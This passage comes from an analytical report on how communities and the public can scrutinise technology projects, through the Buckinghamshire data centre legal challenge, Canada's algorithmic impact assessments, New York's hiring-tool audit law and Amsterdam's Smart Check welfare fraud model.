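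In March 2024 Greystoke and its partner Altrad applied again, with two buildings instead of three and less than half the floor area. The council refused in June, the developers appealed, and the government took over the decision. An inspector held a five-day public inquiry in December 2024 and recommended approval. A minister granted permission on 9 July 2025, and the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2025) published the decision with the inspector's report.

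Both the council and the government had decided that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. At the inquiry, two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, objected that a data centre uses a lot of electricity and water. The developers' answers satisfied the inspector. He explained why he accepted that no assessment was necessary in a single paragraph, which contained no estimate of the site's annual water or electricity use.

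The developers said that air would cool the servers, so water demand would be limited and in line with other commercial premises of that size. Their sustainability statement read, "Data Centres will conserve water and set ambitious water conservation targets." Residents could not learn from this what the targets were or who would have to meet them.

The developers said more about electricity, but it was hard to interpret. Their energy strategy proposed reusing waste heat and installing solar panels and heat pumps, which together could meet 100% of the buildings' "regulated demand", but only for their "administrative function". In British building rules, regulated energy covers uses such as heating, lighting and ventilation, but not plug-in equipment. A reader could easily think the 100% covered the whole site, even though servers account for most of a data centre's consumption. Foxglove and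 Global Action Plan told the inquiry that nobody had explained whether the "administrative" functions included running and cooling the servers.

The strategy also relied on an industry pledge to match 75% of electricity demand with renewable or carbon-free energy by the end of 2025, and all of it by the end of 2030. The first date would pass before anyone could build the centre. The developers planned to sell the site to an unnamed data centre company, and the campaigners pointed out that the developers could not guarantee that a future operator would keep the pledge. The buyer had already secured a grid connection, and the inspector relied on the grid operator's finding that there was no reason to refuse it, but that finding concerned local supply and was of little use in assessing emissions.

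People near the site could read the application and inquiry documents on the council's website, write to the inspector and speak at the inquiry. But some complained that the developer had not consulted the public on the application, and the parish council said there had been no dialogue with it. Residents raised concerns about asbestos in the old landfill, flooding, lorries, air pollution and the loss of countryside, while the Colne Valley Park Trust, a local conservation group, mentioned electricity and waste heat and asked why the developer did not plan to generate its own power.

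Several residents also argued that there were better sites on land that industry had already used. They were at a disadvantage because the council and the developers had signed an agreed statement that the need for data centres was "overwhelming" and that the Slough area had no reasonable alternatives outside the Green Belt that could meet it in full. The only alternatives the inquiry considered were other sites. A full assessment would also have had to describe any alternative designs and technologies the developers had studied, and explain the effects in a non-technical summary.

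Foxglove and Global Action Plan also argued at the inquiry that the government should give no weight to environmental promises unless it imposed conditions to ensure they were kept. The minister nonetheless counted the project's contribution to mitigating climate change in its favour. The permission came with 49 conditions, covering bats, newts, noise, backup generator emissions and a bridleway with a rubber surface four metres wide. One condition required the developer to get at least 10% of the site's regulated energy from decentralised and renewable or low-carbon sources. No condition limited the site's total electricity use or the water used for cooling.

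### How the challenge ended

The two groups began legal action in August 2025. By January 2026, more than 900 people had donated over £22,500. Leigh Day, the groups' solicitors, argued that the inspector had failed to consider whether the centre's use of natural resources, including drinking water, would significantly affect the environment. ARY News' *UK court gives go-ahead to challenge to large data centre* reports a second argument, that the ministry had not assessed the electricity needed to power and cool the computers, which is much more than the offices need.

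On 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing, the government conceded the case. In a letter quoted by Computer Weekly, it admitted a "serious logical error". Officials had decided that the project needed no EIA because the developers' energy and sustainability statements described measures to reduce its effects, but the permission did not secure all of those measures. The government accepted that its reasons were inadequate and that the permission should be quashed. Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* links the concession to a recent Supreme Court ruling in another planning case, *CG Fry*.

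This was essentially the argument the campaigners had put to the inspector 13 months earlier. They had drawn it from documents the developers had already published, by comparing what was promised in the energy strategy with what was required by the conditions. The judges never had to decide how much water or electricity the centre would use. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* calls the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn", but warns developers that they now need legally secured mitigation for large, environmentally sensitive schemes.

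Greystoke kept defending the permission, and the High Court let the claim proceed. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the developer accepted that a contract with the council would have to make the measures binding. The group welcomed the new renewable energy commitments. It did not report that anyone would carry out a full assessment, and it kept campaigning for the government to require one for every data centre.

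The campaigners therefore turned vague promises into enforceable ones, which is more than most of the French works councils won in court. But the residents had objected to the data centre itself, and they still expected it to be built. Leigh Tugwood, co-chair of the Iver Heath Residents' Association, said that holding developers to their word "should be the bare minimum".

The case also gives some reason to doubt that skipping an assessment saves time. The developers avoided one in 2024, then spent nine months after the approval in a dispute over whether they should have done it. An assessment might have taken about as long, and it would have given the residents estimates of the effects to examine, but opponents could have challenged the assessment too.

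The government has continued to speed up approvals. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in the UK* (2026) explains that since January 2026, ministers have been able to let large data centres in England use the national procedure for major infrastructure, bypassing the local council. The firm advises developers to consider carefully whether they need an EIA, and cites the Buckinghamshire case as a warning against relying on voluntary commitments.

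Foxglove and Global Action Plan have since started a similar case, which *NEW CASE* (McGregor, 2026) announced on 7 December. Central Bedfordshire Council had approved a data centre for Amazon near Houghton Regis without an EIA. The groups say that the site could use as much electricity in a year as York and North Yorkshire, and that neither Amazon nor its developers gave the council reliable figures for power, water or carbon emissions.

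## Published algorithm assessments in Canada and New York City

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems before buying them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out the plan. An agency would announce the system it wanted, publish its own assessment of the likely effects and invite comments. Outside researchers could examine the system, and people could formally challenge the agency if its assessment was inadequate.

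Canada's federal government introduced a compulsory assessment the following year, and New York City passed a narrower law on hiring tools in 2021. Both require an organisation to publish something about a system before using it, but neither gives the public a right to comment on the assessment first or to have a bad one redone.

### The Canadian questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These decisions, such as whether to grant a work permit, affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person or business. The official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) and publish the final results before the system goes into production. Departments have had to comply since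 April 2020.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers simple rule-based tools as well as AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems. It also excludes systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified them. A pilot counts as production if its results are used in decisions about real people, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by calling a system a trial. French employers have tried to avoid consultation that way.

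According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments fill in the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch, to check that the answers describe what they built. They have to publish only the second set of answers, and by then they have made most of their design choices. The directive sets no minimum period between publication and launch, and it does not require departments to invite or answer public comments. An English court would probably not consider this consultation at a formative stage.

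### From answers to impact levels

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these points and questions about the effects of the decision for up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score drops by 15%; otherwise the score stays the same.

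Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III of four. If it also had 62 mitigation points, the department would subtract 15% from the risk score. That would leave 76.5 points, or 45% of the maximum, and move the system down to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III.

The department answers all these questions itself. If it does not know an answer, it is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question, a department can lower its score by knowing less about its own system.

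The level determines what else the department must do. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level and share of maximum score | Notice | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact (0–25%) | None | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate (26–50%) | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | At least one expert; review or summary published before launch | The system may decide alone | None |
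| III: high (51–75%) | As Level II, plus published documentation about the system | As Level II | A person must make the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV: very high (76–100%) | As Level III | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

The expert at Level II can be an academic, a government employee or a contractor. From Level II upwards, the department must also explain its decision to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. At Level I, a general explanation on a website is enough. Draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would extend the notice to Level I and require departments to record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system.

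### An assessment of employment insurance claims

When Canada's employment department receives new information about a claim for unemployment benefits, it recalculates the payment. It may find that it owes the claimant money, that the claimant owes it money, or that nothing changes. The department has received about 300,000 of these cases each year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a machine learning model to predict the result for claims that were no longer active. It planned to close the cases the model labelled "no change" and let officers concentrate on the others.

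In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model scores 30 points for risk. Answers about data contributed 18 of them, including four each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems. The department rated the effects on rights, equality, health, personal finances and the environment as "little to no impact", and each of these ratings added one point. The other seven points came from answers about the project and the decision.

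The department's 29 mitigation points were too few to earn the deduction. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a maximum risk score of 126. If that scale applied, the department's risk score of 30 came to 24%, near the top of Level I, so the directive required neither notice to claimants nor peer review.

A different answer to one question would have put the model at Level II. Employment and Social Development Canada had already published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a related model that it used once on older claims. In that assessment, the department answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points to the score. It answered no for the later model. Three more points would have brought the later model's score to 33, or 26%,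 which is enough for Level II. The department may have had a good reason to change its answer, but it did not publish one. The earlier model scored only 27 and was still at Level II, presumably because the questionnaire had a lower maximum score at the time.

A claimant who found the later assessment online would learn a fair amount about the plan but less about the risk to her money.

| Subject | What she could learn | What she could not learn |
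|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To close recalculations that change nothing and shorten the backlog | How much time the model would save |
| Method | A random forest, which combines many decision trees, sorts claims into three groups | Which facts about a claim affect the prediction |
| Errors | A 90% accuracy figure; the worst case is an underpaid claimant whose claim the model labels "no change" | How many such claimants the model misses, and what they lose |
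| Bias | The department has a process for testing its data, but did no gender-based analysis | How the test works and what it found |
| Alternatives | The department considered processes without automation | What they were and what was wrong with them |
| Consultation | Five kinds of internal office took part, and nobody outside the federal government | What concerns they raised |
| Safeguards | Staff check random cases, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it | Whether anyone will tell her that the department has closed her case |

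The last safeguard is weak without a notice, because a claimant who has never heard of the model has little reason to ask about an old claim.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many underpaid claimants the model misses. In the earlier assessment, the department estimated that only about 10% of recalculations changed the benefit. If that also holds for the later model, marking every claim "no change" would be right about 90% of the time while missing every underpaid claimant. The figure could instead mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that really have no change, but that measure excludes underpaid claimants altogether. The earlier assessment estimated their loss at $300 for the median case and $900 on average, but the later one omits these amounts.

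An expert reviewer would probably have asked about this. They might also have noticed that the department said in one answer that the system connected to other IT systems, and in another that it was a closed system with no such connections.

Other departments have used the form to say that they will keep something secret. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from the immigration department, IRCC, covers two tools that sort work permit applications and find routine applicants eligible. The tools scored 52 points, which put them at Level II. The department answered that the algorithm would not be a trade secret, so the form added no points for secrecy. But the department also wrote that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the immigration system. An applicant could learn that the tools never refuse anyone and that officers make the final decisions, but not what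 makes an application routine.

### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to produce assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that the only assessment so far came from the Treasury Board itself. The immigration department had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2023). The whole government had published 18 by April 2024, when CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that researchers had compiled a much longer list of federal AI projects.

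These numbers do not give a compliance rate, since departments do not need to assess AI that plays no part in administrative decisions. But outsiders could not easily tell which systems were exempt and which ones departments had failed to assess. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, a related article in The Conversation, called for a register of government AI. It reports that advocates want registers to include audit results, the datasets and variables in use, and each system's intended purpose.

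The Canadian government published its first register of federal AI uses in November 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) promised Canadians information about where and how federal institutions use AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. About 44% of all entries, some 180 systems, were still in development, so the public could find them on the register before their launch, often much earlier than an impact assessment would have appeared.

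But the entries gave people little to object to. Almost a quarter did not specify the data. Few explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and many described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning errors. None of the fields Das and colleagues list covers alternatives, accuracy or how to complain. The register describes the employment insurance model as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change", which presents a prediction as a fact. Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

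The study of Canada's AI register examined how departments describe their systems rather than how the systems perform, and another team might have coded some entries differently. The register was also a first attempt. Scassa explains in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the government released the data as a starting point for a consultation, which ran until 31 March 2026, and that the final register could look quite different. Even an entry with little detail can help a journalist or a union decide which department to question.

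*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation for the gap by distinguishing a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. Canada's directive binds the official in charge, and the Treasury Board decides what happens if that official ignores it. The directive gives claimants no procedure for demanding a missing assessment or contesting a score.

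Governments also seem to find it easier to keep a list of AI systems than to continue telling people about them. Gaikwad and colleagues note that a 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept the inventories.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services when they use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

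- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the categories of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) treats the description of specific risks as the crucial part of an Article 27 assessment. Canada's department could put "little to no impact" beside each heading and add a standard paragraph. A European agency has to connect a particular harm to a particular group, which should make a vague answer easier to spot. But Article 27 does not require the agency to describe alternatives, and the assessment produces no score that would trigger a peer review.

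The organisation sends the results to a market surveillance authority, not to the people affected. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Anyone can read these entries, except those on law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section. Banks and insurers do not have to publish a summary. The Act's recitals suggest involving representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it.

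The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*). The EU postponed them through amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty in Article 27 now starts on 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how organisations will carry it out.

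### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, prescribes a calculation and applies only to automated tools that screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion. It would cover the call centre's scoring tool only if managers used the scores to decide whom to promote, since the law doesn't cover bonuses.

An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess and include instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. The employer can post the notice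 on the jobs page of its website, where a candidate may not see it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the tool selects 400 of the men (40%) and 240 of the women (30%). Dividing each selection rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio of 1.0 for men and 0.75 for women. If a tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

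US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected woman might cite that figure in a claim under other laws. The ratio also shows only one kind of problem. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group, even though its choices would have nothing to do with who could do the job. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

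*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find this information. In the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

Many of the others may have broken no law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and it does not have to disclose this decision. Wright and colleagues therefore could not tell a company that was breaking the law from one that had no covered tool, a problem they called "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean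 the tools are fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law does not apply.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the same law from the auditors' side. In 16 interviews, experts and practitioners complained about the law's unclear definition and how hard it was to get data from employers and vendors. According to Gaikwad and colleagues' summary of this research, the city established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms.

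Enforcement has been weak too. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025, found that the city department responsible for the law relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

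The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because a candidate would need to know that a tool had screened her, that the employer owed her notice and that a city department takes complaints. An employer that ignores the law won't tell her about the screening. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, which is unlikely to deter a large company unless the city counts every violation separately.

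### Choosing what counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an impact is a measurement that stands in for the harm people suffer in their own lives, and that whoever designs or carries out the assessment chooses that measurement. If it is a poor substitute, an organisation can score well while people get hurt. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want the people who may suffer the harm to help decide what an assessment measures.

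The Canadian forms support this argument. In the earlier employment insurance assessment, officials wrote that the amounts at stake were too small to have a significant effect on health and well-being. They may be right about the median loss of $300, but someone who had been out of work for months might disagree about $900. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government. The immigration department reasoned that tools which can only approve people cannot harm anyone, but an applicant whose file goes to an officer while others get faster treatment might count the extra wait as an impact. In New York, the city government rather than the employer chose what to measure, which makes the measurement harder to manipulate, but the audit still does not measure how disabled candidates fare.

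*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains why stricter rules can't easily fix this. The organisation that builds a system knows most about it, so any law requiring assessments has to leave that organisation some discretion. Inside a company, lawyers who want to avoid liability and managers who want to launch will influence how it uses that discretion. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will do much in the short term to make companies find and reduce harms early.

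He still supports them, partly because they leave a record. Regulators can learn from the documents even when companies don't fully comply, and engineers may gradually come to see the work as part of their job. The employment insurance case gives this view some support. Outsiders can notice the changed answer about public scrutiny only because the department published both assessments.

The questionnaire has also improved with use. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team that runs it calls it a work in progress. The older version offered a department one point for consulting anyone outside the federal government. The current version offers up to ten points for consultation in general and asks whether the consultation revealed concerns and how the department will address them.

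The better argument for self-assessment is that it can improve the system's design. Officials who answer the questions at the start have to consider a process without automation, a way for people to appeal and a record of each decision while these are still easy to add. An outside auditor who arrives a week before launch can do much less. Mitigation points may also give a project manager a reason to ask for a feature that the team would otherwise drop to meet the deadline.

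This is plausible, but the public cannot check it because departments do not have to publish their design-stage answers. If Canada required them to publish both these and their later answers, readers could see whether a department had changed its system or only its answers. They would also see the plan early enough to object to it.

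## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its critics

Amsterdam told benefit recipients about a planned fraud model about a year and a half before using it on live applications. Canada's departments can publish their assessments much later in the process. The recipients' representatives asked Amsterdam to drop the model. The city changed the design and continued, then abandoned the model in November 2023 after a disappointing pilot.

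The city developed the model, Smart Check, in-house, so no vendor could withhold the details. When reporters requested them, the city handed over several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on data it couldn't share under privacy law. The reporters published their findings in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the main article, from MIT Technology Review, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and gives the figures.

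### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can delay money she needs. If the city pays her too much by mistake, however, she may have to repay the excess and fall into debt. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. According to a forecast in one internal document, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

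Amsterdam intended Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications deserved a closer look. The final version used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. If the applicant's risk score was above 0.56, the application went to the investigators. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

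Officials had reasons to expect the model to be fairer than the caseworkers. The city could examine every factor in the model and remove the ones it disliked, whereas a caseworker's suspicions are hard to inspect. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An older scorecard, which Amsterdam had since abandoned, counted gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

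The training data were a weak point because they covered only people the city had already investigated. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warns that a model trained on such records can reproduce old biases. If caseworkers had wrongly judged members of one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to flag that group more often too.

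### What the Participation Council knew

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives advised the city on welfare policy and was separate from the elected city council.

*Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account from Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the Participation Council with valuable input. It reports that at the end of 2021 the project team gave the council's members a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, the data and factors it used, the bias analysis and the effect on how staff worked. The members asked questions, and two more meetings followed. This was far more than the French works councils usually received. An English court would probably call this a formative stage, since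 the team was still choosing the variables.

But the Participation Council did not have the most useful results when it sent its advice in March 2022. The city first tested the model on recent applications in May, using applications made up to 28 March, so any bias analysis the team presented in 2021 could not have included this test. The council had to judge the model without knowing how often it wrongly flagged people in practice, or whether caseworkers did any better.

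None of the accounts mentions an expert who worked for the Participation Council. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reviewed AI systems for the city and became one of Smart Check's strongest critics. He saw the plan in February 2023, eleven months after the council gave its advice.

### Objections to performance and objections to purpose

The Participation Council wanted the project discontinued because it affected "the fundamental rights of citizens". Its reasons included objections to both performance and purpose. An objection to performance is that a system will work badly or unfairly, and an organisation can answer it by testing or changing the system. An objection to purpose is that the organisation should not use such a system for this task, however well it works.

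The complaint about bias was mostly about how the model performed. Members argued that it was discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. The team removed age and some other variables, and later tested the model for bias against several groups. The consultation worked on this point because members identified a specific fault and the city corrected it before the model processed anyone's application.

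The other complaints were harder to fix:

- Proportionality. Only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the members considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way.
- Consent and democratic control. Every application would go through the model, and the members objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. The elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month in which the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.
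- The record of earlier systems. The national tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) concluded that it is almost impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. That is a little unfair, because the childcare scandal was evidence of what can happen when officials trust a risk score, and a bias test on a new model cannot show how officials will treat the people it flags. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worried that such a system would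 let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

The city had answers for its critics. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city also took more care over personal data, and it defended the model's proportionality by arguing that greater accuracy would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. Officials could have added that caseworkers already read every application. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on the model being better than the caseworkers. Critics had objected to the model's purpose, and the city responded with a prediction about its performance that the pilot could prove wrong.

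De Zwart warned that even if the model treated migrants and women fairly on average, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing can detect this only if the groups are large enough. If a city splits 1,600 applications by sex, nationality and parenthood, it has eight groups of about 200 people. Splitting those groups across 20 postcode areas leaves about ten people in each, too few to measure discrimination reliably.

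He also questioned whether a government may use past data to predict what its citizens will do, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Some advocates for benefit recipients also wanted the city to focus instead on living costs, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and its distrust of the people it was supposed to help.

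The distrust extends beyond one committee. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, with Smart Check as an example. A hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust in the AI only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected its use.

To some extent the two sides were answering different questions, because the project team wanted advice on how to build the model and the Participation Council was advising on whether to build it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which uses Smart Check as an example, now asks city staff to be clear from the start about the scope of participation and what they will do with people's input. If the team had said in 2021 that stopping was not an option, the Participation Council's members could have taken their case to elected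 councillors a year earlier.

### Bias before and after correction

To test for bias, the city chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version, this share was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch nationals, a relative difference of about 30%.

By a different measure, the model appears to have been harder on the Dutch instead. Of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of those without Dutch nationality. Both results can be true because the model flagged 53% of the non-Dutch group and only 35% of the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, equalising one measure generally makes another less equal.

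The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement about fairness rather than a technical finding, and people who had been through such investigations might have had views on it. By then the Participation Council had stopped engaging with the project. Members who object to a system's purpose may have good reason to withdraw, but they also lose their influence over how the organisation measures harm.

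The table shows whom caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion.

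The correction almost removed the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged more men than women, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had worsened an existing bias against full-time parents. The city later said its own bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

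### The live pilot

The pilot took place between spring and late summer 2023, though sources differ on the dates and put its length at about three to five months. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and people it flagged could now face a real investigation.

According to the investigation, the model led to more welfare investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed them. It also now wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of what the first tests had shown.

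The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The team could easily have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the difference in wrong flags between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 82 women and 67 men, a difference of 22%. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags. A pilot of this size could show signs of bias but could not rule it out.

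Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it offers no figures. The reporters' version is more convincing because it rests on counts that the city supplied, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications separately during the pilot. If caseworkers did not, any comparison with them had to rely on older data.

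The city's public register contains none of this information. Its entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists more equal treatment, better selection and fewer unnecessary investigations as advantages. The entry does not report the pilot's results.

### What ended the project

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop using the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the elected council that he had decided to end the pilot. Councillors received the evaluation in February 2024, held a technical session on it in March and accepted his decision on 17 April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

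The city ended the project because of the pilot results. The Participation Council had asked it to do so 20 months earlier, but the city had gone ahead. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm whose pilot had shown "enormous bias".

But the objections probably made those results harder to excuse. De Koning's team wanted about another 12 months to improve the model, and with results this uncertain, a less closely watched project might have got them. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, a standard few systems could meet. He also said that some parties would rightly have criticised him had he continued. The effect of the figures is difficult to separate from that of the people who were ready to use them. Still, Openresearch.amsterdam goes too far in presenting the end of the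 project largely as a success for citizen participation.

The decision also returned applicants to a process that, by the city's own tests, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised to hear that caseworkers discriminated, and said the group had always maintained this. But the city had measured the bias only because it was building Smart Check. If it had dropped the project in March 2022, the applicants in the pilot would have avoided a faulty model, but the city might never have produced figures on bias among its own staff.

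In a 2024 letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias, because everyone has it. He announced a trial of random checks alongside those based on suspicion. Random checks can reveal errors among people nobody suspects, which the records used to train Smart Check could not.

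### If the results had been good

If the pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer investigations, the Participation Council's objections about bias would have been much weaker, but those about proportionality, consent and profiling would have remained. The council could have repeated its advice, lobbied elected councillors or gone to the press, but its role was only advisory, so it had no power to delay a launch or withhold agreement. A French works council can delay a launch through the courts, and a German one can sometimes withhold agreement.

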